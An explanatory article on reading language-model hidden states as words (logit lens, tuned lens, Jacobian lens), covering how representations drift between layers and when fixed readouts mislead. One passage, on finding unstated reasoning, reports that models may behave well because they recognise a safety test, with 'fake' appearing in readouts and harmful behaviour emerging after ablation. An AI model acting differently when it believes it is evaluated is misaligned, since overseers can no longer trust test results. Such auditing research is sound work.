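# Reading a language model's hidden states as words: how representations shift between layers and when a fixed readout misleads

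## What it means to read a hidden state as words

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Most current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer revises a set of vectors called hidden states. The model turns only the last layer's hidden states into words. The earlier ones are unlabeled lists of numbers, often several thousand long.

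Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, can inspect those earlier states with little computation. They take the step that turns the last hidden state into words and apply it to an earlier one, sometimes after a correction. This kind of procedure, called a readout, produces a ranked list of vocabulary entries for any layer and any position in the text. For the text "Miles Davis plays the", Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page of course notes on interpretability, gives the top entry at successive layers as "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". Whether this sequence shows a thought taking shape depends on what the list measures, and there are at least four possibilities.

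### The forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model over one input. It begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they cut: Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for people with no background in machine learning, mention that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a vector for each token. Call this starting vector h_0. Each layer computes an update from the current state and adds it on:

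h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)

The notation comes from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023). It does not show that the update F_l at one position also depends on the states at other positions. A layer consists of attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the state at each position separately. Attention can draw only on the current and earlier positions, so in "The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun is", the state at "fourth" cannot depend on the word "planet".

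Since every layer adds to the state, the last state of a model with L layers is an earlier state plus everything that came after it:

h_L = h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_{l+1}(h_{l+1}) + … + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})

This running sum is the residual stream. A layer can cancel what an earlier layer added by adding its negative, so content can disappear between layers as well as accumulate.

After the last layer the model normalises the vector, which brings it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. That matrix has one row per vocabulary token, about 50,000 rows in GPT-2 and more than 250,000 in BLOOM. The product is one score per token, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

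logits = W_U norm(h_L)

p(v) = exp(logit_v) / Σ_u exp(logit_u)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. To write more than one token, the model appends the token it just produced to the input and runs again.

The model predicts the next word at every position of the input, not only at the end. This confused people in a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held with thirteen philosophy graduate students, and it is easy to forget when looking at a readout. At "planet" in the sentence above, the model's output is a guess at the next word, probably "from", though the state there may also hold information for later use.

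### Directions, distances and ablation

A direction is a vector whose length is ignored. If u is a direction of length one, the amount of u in a state h is the dot product u·h, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The logit for "red" is likewise the dot product of the "red" row of W_U with the normalised final state. Many researchers suppose that models also store concepts along directions inside the network, with one direction for Mars, for example, and another for Spanish. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

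A basis is a set of directions used as coordinate axes, and the residual stream has no special basis. Rotating every state, and the weights of every layer to match, would leave the computation unchanged. A single entry in the vector therefore need not mean anything on its own, and reading a state requires knowing which directions to look along. W_U supplies directions that fit the last layer, but earlier layers may store the same content along different ones.

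KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. If the model is certain of "red" and a readout gives "red" a one-in-eight chance, the divergence is 3 bits.

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a hidden state h and then running the remaining layers. Replacing h with h − (u·h)u removes a direction u of length one. If the output changes, and the operation did no other damage, the later layers depended on what is now missing. An unchanged output is weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a second copy of the information or another path through the network may have preserved the behaviour.

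Activation patching, a close relative of ablation, overwrites a state with the corresponding state from a different text. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it while the model processed "The Colosseum is in the city of". The output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A readout of the transplanted state ranked "France" first and "Paris" third, so its top word was not the word the state led the model to produce.

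### Four questions about one list of words

Given "The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun is", a capable model outputs "red". A natural way to get there is to work out that the fourth planet is Mars and then that Mars is red. Mars is an intermediate concept: the model may need it on the way, yet it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Suppose a readout of some middle layer, taken at the final "is", puts "Mars" at the top. Someone who sees this could take it as an answer to any of these:

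- What would the model output if it stopped at this layer?
- What will the model output in the end?
- What information does the state contain?
- What in the state do later layers use?

Stopping at layer l amounts to setting all later updates in the sum to zero. This leaves W_U norm(h_l), which is the logit lens, the simplest readout. Its list is correct by definition for a model cut off at layer l, but it is less clear why that model matters, since nobody trained the network to stop there. "Mars" is also a bad completion of the sentence, which suggests that the state is not a rough draft of the answer.

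If the readout is meant to predict the model's final output, the right word is "red", and a readout that returns "Mars" has failed. The natural measure is the KL divergence between the readout's distribution and the model's final one. A readout can score very well on this measure without showing how the model reached its output. If a middle layer contains enough information to make "red" a good guess, a readout fitted to the final output will return "red" at that layer, whether or not the model has finished the step from planet to colour.

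A hidden state can hold several kinds of information at once, so no single word fully describes it. The state at "is" may hold Mars, the fact that a colour should follow, the grammar of the sentence and the identity of the current token. Researchers often test for a property with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property from hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the state, but the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. For example, if a state holds only "fourth planet", a flexible enough probe could learn the order of the planets during training and return "Mars". Readouts are also limited to vocabulary entries. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a readout might show only as "photo", the start of many other words.

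A state can contain Mars without the model using it to produce the answer. "The red planet" is a stock phrase, and a model could have learned a direct link from "fourth planet" to "red", with Mars present as a by-product. The readout cannot show whether the model uses Mars, so one has to change the state, for instance by replacing Mars with Neptune, and see whether the colour changes.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and a readout of the middle layers showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the hidden states with an ant component and left the rest unchanged, the model's top answer changed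 from 8 to 6. In this case, the word in the readout named something that later layers used.

A word in the readout can name something the model uses for some tasks but not for others. The same researchers gave the model eight short passages and set several tasks on each, and the name of the passage's language appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. For a Spanish passage, they then replaced Spanish with French inside the model. When asked to name the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still answered correctly when asked whether the passage switched languages partway through. The model clearly used some representation of Spanish to write Spanish, but not the one the readout had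 picked up. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, similarly notes that finding a concept in an intermediate state does not establish that the model uses it downstream.

Even careful writers switch between these questions. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens in one place as showing what the model would predict if computation stopped, in another as estimating which token the model is likely to predict next, and in their summary as examining what a representation contains. Each description is defensible, but the correct readout for the planet prompt would depend on which one is used. The word "faithful", which is common in this literature, is similarly ambiguous, because a readout can be faithful to what the state holds but not to what later layers use.

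Real readouts of the same hidden states disagree on a prompt like this one. Gurnee and colleagues applied three of them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt that leads through Mars to "red", numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The tuned lens, which is fit to the model's final output, gave "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" higher up. The Jacobian lens, which estimates what a state tends to make the model output now or later, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". At layer 38, the tuned lens correctly predicted the final output but did not rank "Mars" first, so someone who had only its list might conclude that the model goes straight to the colour.

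### Dating knowledge and finding unstated reasoning

Readouts can be used to estimate the layer at which information is present in a model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, gives an example with Gemma 3 4B, an open model of 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". It reports that under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" become visible after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21, about five layers earlier than under the logit lens, and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. This is one prompt on one small model, so the size of the gap may not be typical, but it shows that a claim such as "the model identifies the animal at layer 26" depends partly on the readout. A word's appearance in a readout shows at best that the information was present by that layer. The information may have been present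 earlier in a form that the readout missed, and the word's appearance doesn't show when later layers began to use it.

The other use is to look for reasoning that a model does not write down. Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can inspect it, but a model can also take a reasoning step inside a forward pass that does not appear in the text. Neuronpedia, a website with interactive interpretability tools, gives the example of Qwen, a model that correctly answers the question about the web-spinning animal without writing any reasoning first. This matters in safety testing, where a model may behave well because it has recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues found that readouts taken during such evaluations sometimes contained "fake" and "fictional", and that ablating the corresponding components could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise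 shown.

When an auditor sees "fake" in a list, it could mean that the text is about something fake. It casts doubt on the model's good behaviour only if later layers use it. The ablation is evidence that they do in some cases, but removing "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, so part of the effect could run through the text it then produces. A list with no suspicious words is harder to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues warn that information a model relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

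## How the directions that carry meaning change from layer to layer

The logit lens can find "dog" in an early hidden state only if that layer stores dog along roughly the direction that W_U maps to "dog" at the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the method therefore assumes all layers use the same coordinates. In a comment on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, Krapu saw no reason in a model's training or structure why "dog" should stay on the same dimension in layers 2, 3 and 4. Yet the logit lens does give sensible words at some intermediate layers, which needs an explanation.

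Each layer only adds an update to the hidden state, which the skip connection carries forward unchanged. Content therefore stays along the same direction unless a layer's update alters it. To move content to a different direction, the update must cancel it along the old direction and add it along the new one.

### What "change of basis" means here

In work on readouts, a change of basis means that the direction carrying a given content moves from layer to layer while the vector space and its axes stay the same, whereas in linear algebra it usually means describing the same vectors with new axes. Belrose and colleagues call this movement representational drift, and it is also called basis drift.

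Rotating the whole model at once does not cause basis drift. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model with 200 million parameters, after giving it normalisation that treats all directions alike. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from the residual stream, and its inverse into every matrix that writes to it. The test loss of about 3.02 nats barely changed. The rotation also applies to W_U, so the logit lens would return the same words.

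One layer cannot switch to new coordinates by itself in this way. If layer 10 wrote its update in new coordinates, the sum would still contain everything from layers 0 to 9 in the old coordinates, and layer 11 would have to read both.

The skip connection also means that large turns require large updates. To turn a component of the state by an angle t without changing its length, a layer must write an update 2 sin(t/2) times as long as the component. That is about half the component's length for a 30-degree turn and 1.41 times its length for a 90-degree turn. Neighbouring layers can therefore easily have similar coordinates even when distant layers do not.

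### A model with two tokens

Take a residual stream with two dimensions and a vocabulary of two words, and leave out normalisation. W_U reads "cat" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). Some layer stores dog as a vector of length 4, but at an angle t from the dog axis, towards cat:

h = (4 sin t, 4 cos t)

These two entries are also the logits for "cat" and "dog", so the fixed readout gives "dog" a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(4 sin t − 4 cos t)).

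| Angle t | Logit for "cat" | Logit for "dog" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.00 | 4.00 | 98% |
| 30° | 2.00 | 3.46 | 81% |
| 45° | 2.83 | 2.83 | 50% |
| 60° | 3.46 | 2.00 | 19% |
| 90° | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2% |

The content is the same in every row, and only the direction that carries it differs. At 30 degrees the readout still ranks the right word first. At 90 degrees it gives "cat" 98%, and nothing in the output signals a problem. Rotating the state back by t before applying W_U restores 98% for "dog" in every row:

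A = [cos t, −sin t; sin t, cos t], A h = (0, 4)

A single hidden state isn't enough to find t, the angle by which a layer's directions have turned. The vector (4, 0) means cat in a layer that hasn't turned and dog in a layer that has turned by 90 degrees. Correcting the readout requires learning the layer's coordinates from many states or from the weights of the layers that follow.

With only two dimensions, content that leaves the dog axis must move towards or away from cat. A real stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and most turns away from "dog" do not lead to any particular word. The dog logit shrinks, and small accidental overlaps with other tokens determine which ones rank highest. The readout is often a jumble, like the word fragments that the logit lens returned for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the planet prompt, but it can also give a wrong word with high confidence.

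### Updates that do not average to zero

A rotation cannot correct every mismatch. The logit lens sets all later updates to zero, but Belrose and colleagues point out that the average of those updates may be far from zero. A network can come to rely on that average as a constant.

Suppose that in the two-token model the later layers add (0, 4) to every state. An early state of (3, 1) gives "cat" 88% under the fixed readout, but it ends up as (3, 5), which gives "dog" 88%. An early state of (5, −1) ends up as (5, 3), which gives "cat" 88%. The fixed readout returns "cat" for both early states because it leaves out the later addition. Adding (0, 4) to the early state before applying W_U corrects this. No direction turns between layers in this example, but without the offset the readout gives "cat" too high a probability on every text.

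### Rogue dimensions and growing vectors

Hidden states often have a few coordinates whose values vary far more than the rest. Belrose and colleagues call these "rogue dimensions", after work by Timkey and van Schijndel. These dimensions tend to appear in some layers but not others, and removing one can badly damage a model's performance.

The size of the rogue dimensions affects the readout through normalisation. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the two-token model, with zero weight for both words, and rescale each state so that its root-mean-square value is 1. The state (0, 4, 0) then gives "dog" a probability of 85%. The state (0, 4, 40) contains the same evidence for "dog" but gives it only 54%, because the large coordinate takes up nearly all of the rescaled vector. In a trained model, the final normalisation and W_U suit the rogue dimensions of the last layer, so the readout from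 a layer with different rogue dimensions can be too flat, too sharp or tilted towards certain tokens.

The outliers are puzzling because extreme values should not concentrate in single coordinates if the choice of axes is arbitrary. In the model that Elhage and colleagues studied, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that at some point exceeded 6 in absolute value. Changing the normalisation did not remove the outliers. But when they trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed as well as before. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the adjustment to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special. On this account, rogue dimensions are mostly a side effect of training, and their presence at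 a layer indicates little about the meaning of the text.

Hidden states also tend to get longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, their length grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming almost five times as large. The final normalisation removes this length, so doubling a state has essentially no effect on its readout. But a component that no layer changes over that stretch ends up with about a fifth of its former share of the vector. Its word can then rank lower in the readout, even though its direction is the same, because later layers write larger updates.

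### Erasing and rewriting

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that a layer tends to remove part of what the previous layer added. They computed the cosine between the whole updates that different layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. For adjacent layers it averaged about −0.2 in five of the seven open model families they studied: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. If two updates are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Updates from layers further apart showed no such opposition.

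This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the cosine between two random vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions is typically within 0.016 of zero. OLMo 7B learned the pattern during pretraining, showing no sign of it after 5% of training but beginning to show it by 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's update, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. However, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern, so not every transformer needs it.

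Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as layers adding candidate content and later layers removing what does not fit. If they are right, a word in a readout may name content that the next layer will remove. That content would be erased without drifting to a new direction.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, provides evidence of rewriting. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features or latents. A crosscoder covers several places in the model and gives each feature a separate direction in each place. A feature is identified by the texts on which it is active, so its direction can change from one place to another.

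The researchers trained a crosscoder on the stream before an MLP and on the output the MLP writes back. Some features appeared in only one of the two, and others in both. For the shared features, the directions before and after the MLP were weakly positively related on average, with wide variation. The MLP seemed to pass on many features along a different direction without otherwise transforming them. The old copy may still be in the stream, in which case the content now lies along a mixture of both directions.

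### How far the layers of Pythia 12B drift apart

Belrose and colleagues measured drift across the layers of Pythia 12B, an open model, in two ways. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies over many texts and which coordinates vary together. They compared two such matrices A and B by treating each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine:

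similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change this measure, so the growth in vector length does not count as drift. Two rogue dimensions appear around layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, the similarity falls smoothly as the distance between layers grows. In many models, the representation also changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens uses for all the other layers.

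Covariance is an indirect measure of where content lies. If half the texts in the two-token model are about cats and half about dogs, a layer that swaps the two axes leaves the covariance matrix unchanged but makes every word in the fixed readout wrong. Conversely, a layer that adds new content changes the covariance even if everything already in the stream stays the same.

The other measurement tests a readout directly. Belrose and colleagues had trained a translator for each layer, a map that makes the layer's readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. They then applied each translator to the other layers. The transfer penalty from layer l to layer m is the increase in prediction loss when the translator T_l receives states from the wrong layer:

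penalty(l → m) = loss(T_l on h_m) − loss(T_l on h_l)

A translator that had learned coordinates unique to its own layer would fail on every other layer. In Pythia 12B, the penalties for using a translator on another layer were mostly low, particularly between nearby layers, so neighbouring layers share most of the coordinates that matter for predicting the next token. This fits the two-token example, where the right word still ranks first after a drift of 30 degrees.

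The two measurements also agree. Across pairs of layers, covariance similarity and transfer penalty had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.78 (on a scale from −1 to 1), so pairs with more similar covariance tended to have lower penalties. However, both quantities depend on the distance between layers, which alone could produce much of the correlation.

Moving a translator from a layer with the rogue dimensions to a layer without them brought a higher penalty than the reverse, as expected if the translator had come to depend on those dimensions. The penalty may also be higher partly because the layers without them are the earliest. Early states contain less information about the next token, so a translator moved to an earlier layer would lose accuracy even if all layers had the same coordinates.

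### Concept directions in newer studies

In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) followed the directions of 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, through 29 models. For each concept, he collected matched pairs of sentences, one expressing the concept and one not. The concept's direction at each layer is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Henry scored how well the groups separate at each layer, divided the layers into regions around the peaks of that score, and compared the directions at the start and end of the main region.

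The cosine between the directions averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. According to Henry, estimation error alone would give a cosine of 0.970, so it is too small to explain this angle. The directions are still related, since two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the groups by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction.

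It is less clear that the same content has moved. A region usually starts at a low point of the separation score. The two groups may differ mainly in wording there, and the concept itself may appear only later in the region. Henry estimates each layer's direction independently and states that "rotation" means a difference between these estimates, not an observed motion. The results come from one independent researcher, and the revised version of the paper withdraws several earlier claims.

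In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) separates movement from new content more directly. He trained nine 12-layer models of the GPT-2 small type from scratch and analysed the five usable ones. He fitted a single rotation between each layer and the next, using about 250,000 hidden states and no concept directions, then checked whether it also carried the concept directions to their new positions. The rotation predicted those positions with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.76 when assuming the directions stay fixed. The average turn was 29 degrees per layer, and nearly the same rotation worked on different texts. The two-token example is therefore reasonable for concepts in the middle of these models, and one matrix per layer could undo most of the drift.

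By contrast, the last few MLPs wrote most of the model's answer. Rotating an earlier state to align it with W_U cannot recover that part, because a rotation can only bring back what the state already holds. Between layers 8 and 11, where the final prediction usually takes shape, the best rotation accounted for only 38% of the change, and 64% of the resulting state was new content. The vectors also became 1.74 times as long, which a rotation cannot do.

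Oskin argues that keeping intermediate content away from the output directions is useful because attention averages information from many positions. If that information included predictions of the next word, averaging would blur them together. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the output directions. That rotation did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own vector, with no averaging, the two rotations did about equal damage.

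Oskin also describes the intermediate content as lying in directions that the unembedding discards, a stronger claim than his measurements support. W_U in these models has 50,257 rows and only 768 columns, so there is probably no direction that it discards completely. Oskin measured the angle between the logits that an update would produce and the model's final logits. An angle near 90 degrees means that the update does not favour the final answer, but it can still favour other words, which can fill the top of a logit-lens list.

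These models are small, but researchers studying larger ones have also found more turning in early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of each layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives ∂h_{l+1}/∂h_l, which describes how a small change in one state affects the next. If a layer did nothing, its Jacobian would be the identity matrix, and every change would keep its direction.

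They compared the 64 input directions that each layer amplifies most with the output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, mainly because the skip connection increasingly outweighs what the layer adds. In OLMo's middle layers, the overlap was 0.95 before training and 0.65 after, so models learn much of this change in direction. The measure covers only the most amplified directions and does not track any named concept. Still, it suggests a possible answer to Krapu's question, which is that W_U fits the states of late layers better because those layers change the axes less.

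### One dictionary for all layers

If content kept the same direction from layer to layer, a single sparse autoencoder could follow it through the whole model. A latent for Mars would turn on at the layer where Mars first appears and stay on for as long as the residual stream held that content. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained such an autoencoder, mainly on Pythia models, using one dictionary for the hidden states of every layer.

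For a single token, most latents were active at only one layer. The researchers had expected many to stay active from layer to layer, because the hidden states of adjacent layers were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. The layer at which a latent was active varied with the text, and over ten million tokens a typical latent was active at many different layers. For one latent on one token, the variance of the active layer's number was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over all tokens.

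Basis drift could explain this. If the direction for Mars turns by 30 degrees at each layer, one latent may match it at layer 8 and a different latent at layer 10. Lawson and colleagues tested the idea with translators that Belrose and colleagues had trained for three small Pythia models. They passed each state through its layer's translator, which should bring all layers closer to the last layer's coordinates, and trained new autoencoders on the results. Latents then stayed active for slightly more layers on a given token, but the overall pattern remained.

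So either drift is not the main reason that latents switch off, or the translators did not remove enough of it. The translators learn to reproduce the model's final output, so their training does not reward aligning content that doesn't affect the next token. Some of the latents may also represent content that lasts for only one layer, as the corrections between adjacent layers would suggest.

Crosscoders do not require a feature to keep the same direction across layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all layers of an 18-layer model and found that most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. The features' directions were much more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept nearly the same direction in all the layers where they were present, while others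 lasted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly, so a single rotation per layer would not describe all of them equally well.

The autoencoder's training may also affect these results. *fmxcoders* (2026), which presents an improved crosscoder, reports that a standard crosscoder assigns each latent a direction in every layer, but on average only one or two layers determine when the latent is active. The directions in the other layers may represent different content that tends to occur alongside whatever activates the latent, so a difference between layers does not necessarily mean that the direction for one piece of content has changed. Hiding random layers during training and using a more compact form of the dictionary roughly doubled the agreement between layers. Latents with high agreement tended to represent recognisable concepts, such as US states and cities, so at least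 some content persists across layers in a form these methods can track.

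## The logit lens: applying the final readout to every layer

The fixed readout works better on some models, including GPT-2, than the drift between layers would suggest. In the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT* (2020), nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final readout to each layer and called the method the logit lens. A few months earlier, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had done much the same with BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, they found that BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any hidden layer.

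### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up vectors for input tokens and to score output tokens. The vectors at both ends of the network therefore translate into words, and the experiment was to see whether the ones in between do too.

The main test text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In very early layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". The next layers gave words of the right grammatical type or register, and later layers gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" before it settled on "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and later a comma, though the text continues with "billion". The comma was the model's own output, so the lens converged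 on the model's prediction even though it was wrong. By the middle layers, the model's final top token was usually already near the top.

nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 mostly "thinks in predictive space", turning each input token into a guess about the next one almost at once and then refining the guess. Part of the evidence was that the input token seemed to vanish after a single layer. The KL divergence from the final output dropped sharply there and then declined smoothly.

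That drop exaggerates the change. Before the first layer, the readout puts nearly all its probability on the input token, because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to read them out. KL divergence is very large when a distribution gives almost no probability to tokens the final output favours, so almost any change away from the input token would have reduced it a lot. After readers raised the problem, nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead and found a much smaller jump. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands, well above the middle of the vocabulary.

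Another test used a text in which one sentence begins "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and the text later ends "Other times, when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readout until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the input token kept an unusually high rank through the layers. Attention may have copied the word from there late in the forward pass. If so, the information was available all along at the earlier position, and someone looking only at the end of the text would have missed it.

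### A model with its later layers removed

The logit lens, softmax(W_U norm(h_l)), leaves out every update made after h_l. The model's actual output includes them:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + … + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})))

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that the logit lens in effect assumes that the updates from later layers are zero. The lens approximates the full model only if those updates make little difference to the output.

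There is a further difference, which comes from the normalisation. Suppose it only divides a state by its size s(h), the root-mean-square of its entries. The model's final logits then split into two parts:

W_U h_L / s(h_L) = W_U h_l / s(h_L) + W_U (F_l + … + F_{L-1}) / s(h_L)

The lens computes W_U h_l / s(h_l). It drops the contribution of the later layers and divides by the size of the early state instead of the final one. Hidden states in GPT-2 XL grow almost fivefold between layers 5 and 41, so the lens at layer 5 shows logits almost five times as large as the same vector would contribute to a readout at layer 41. A slight preference for a word can therefore look like a firm prediction, even though later updates would outweigh it.

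Removing a single layer usually does little harm. When Belrose and colleagues deleted the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only the loss of the first layer badly damaged the model's predictions. In at least 95% of cases, each layer's update also pointed at least slightly in a direction that reduces the prediction loss. Both results support the idea that layers gradually refine a prediction. But the cosine between the update and that direction never exceeded 0.05, so most of each update did something else. The lens at layer 10 also removes more than twenty layers at once, and their combined effect can be large even if removing any one of them does little harm.

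### Confidence without evidence

A readout would be safer if it could indicate when a state contains no evidence about the next token. The final normalisation removes the state's length, which might otherwise have served as this signal. In the two-token model, the state (4, 0) contains a hundred times as much "cat" as (0.04, 0). Without normalisation, the readout gives "cat" a probability of 98% for the first state and 51% for the second. Rescaling each state to a root-mean-square value of 1 turns both into (1.41, 0), so "cat" gets 80% in both cases.

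Softmax adds to the problem because its probabilities always sum to one, so some token must come out on top. Suppose that 50,000 logits are noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The highest will be about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is 1, the top token gets a probability of about 0.08%, too low to look like a prediction. If the standard deviation is 10, it often gets more than half of the probability. The spread of the logits depends on W_U and the normalisation, which training fitted to the last layer's states, not to earlier ones.

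Restricting the readout to a few permitted answers makes misleading confidence even more likely. If "A" has a probability of 0.1% and "B" has 0.01%, a readout limited to those two letters gives "A" 91%. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), a study of language models used as fake-news detectors, measures confidence over both the whole vocabulary and two answer letters. The two measures agreed closely on the large effects. But in the middle layers, the top token in the whole vocabulary was often an ordinary word rather than either letter, and the paper treats only the upper layers as informative.

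Some neurons also adjust a model's confidence by changing the length of the final state. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. The neurons write large values along directions that W_U maps to almost zero, so they barely affect the logits directly. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing along them lengthens the state, so the final normalisation shrinks its other components. The probabilities become more even, but their ranking barely changes. Rogue dimensions can flatten a readout in the same way.

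The logit lens leaves these neurons out at every earlier layer, so its probabilities can be too high even when an earlier state already has the right ranking along the right directions. A word's rank is safer to interpret than its probability, although the ranking has problems too.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

In May 2021, nostalgebraist extended the work to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, the lens worked fairly well on GPT-2 models of various sizes. On the smaller GPT-Neo models, the commenter says, it returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, and the results were somewhat better on the larger ones.

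nostalgebraist's repair was to keep the model's last layer and skip only the ones in between:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l + F_last(h_l)))

This version still runs the last layer, so if that layer converts states into the coordinates W_U was trained to read, the conversion still happens. But the layer also receives states unlike any it received in training, and its update can add new content as well as convert what is there. Belrose and colleagues found that this fix only partly worked. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

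The same forum discussion suggests how a readout can fail so completely. In the smallest GPT-Neo, the vectors for input tokens share a large constant component. The average of all these vectors has a length of 11, and a typical vector has a length of 11.4, which leaves a length of only about 3 for the part specific to the token. Scoring these vectors against the matrix they came from returns the input token almost every time in GPT-2, but in GPT-Neo it always returns the token with the longest vector, because the shared component overwhelms the specific one. Subtracting the average reduced the mean cosine between token vectors from 0.93 to 0.002. This test covers only the vectors that enter the first layer, so it doesn't establish why the lens fails at later layers, but a constant component that persisted into those layers would have the same effect.

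The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of these models' layers, the lens often ranked the current input token first. For BLOOM 560M, it gave the input token a very high probability at many positions. When a model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to read them out, any part of the input vector that remains in the residual stream raises the input token's logit. GPT-2 also shares its matrix, but it may avoid the problem by transforming the input early. A commenter in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* reports that GPT-2's first MLP seems to hold most of the information about the current token, and that removing it ruins the model's performance.

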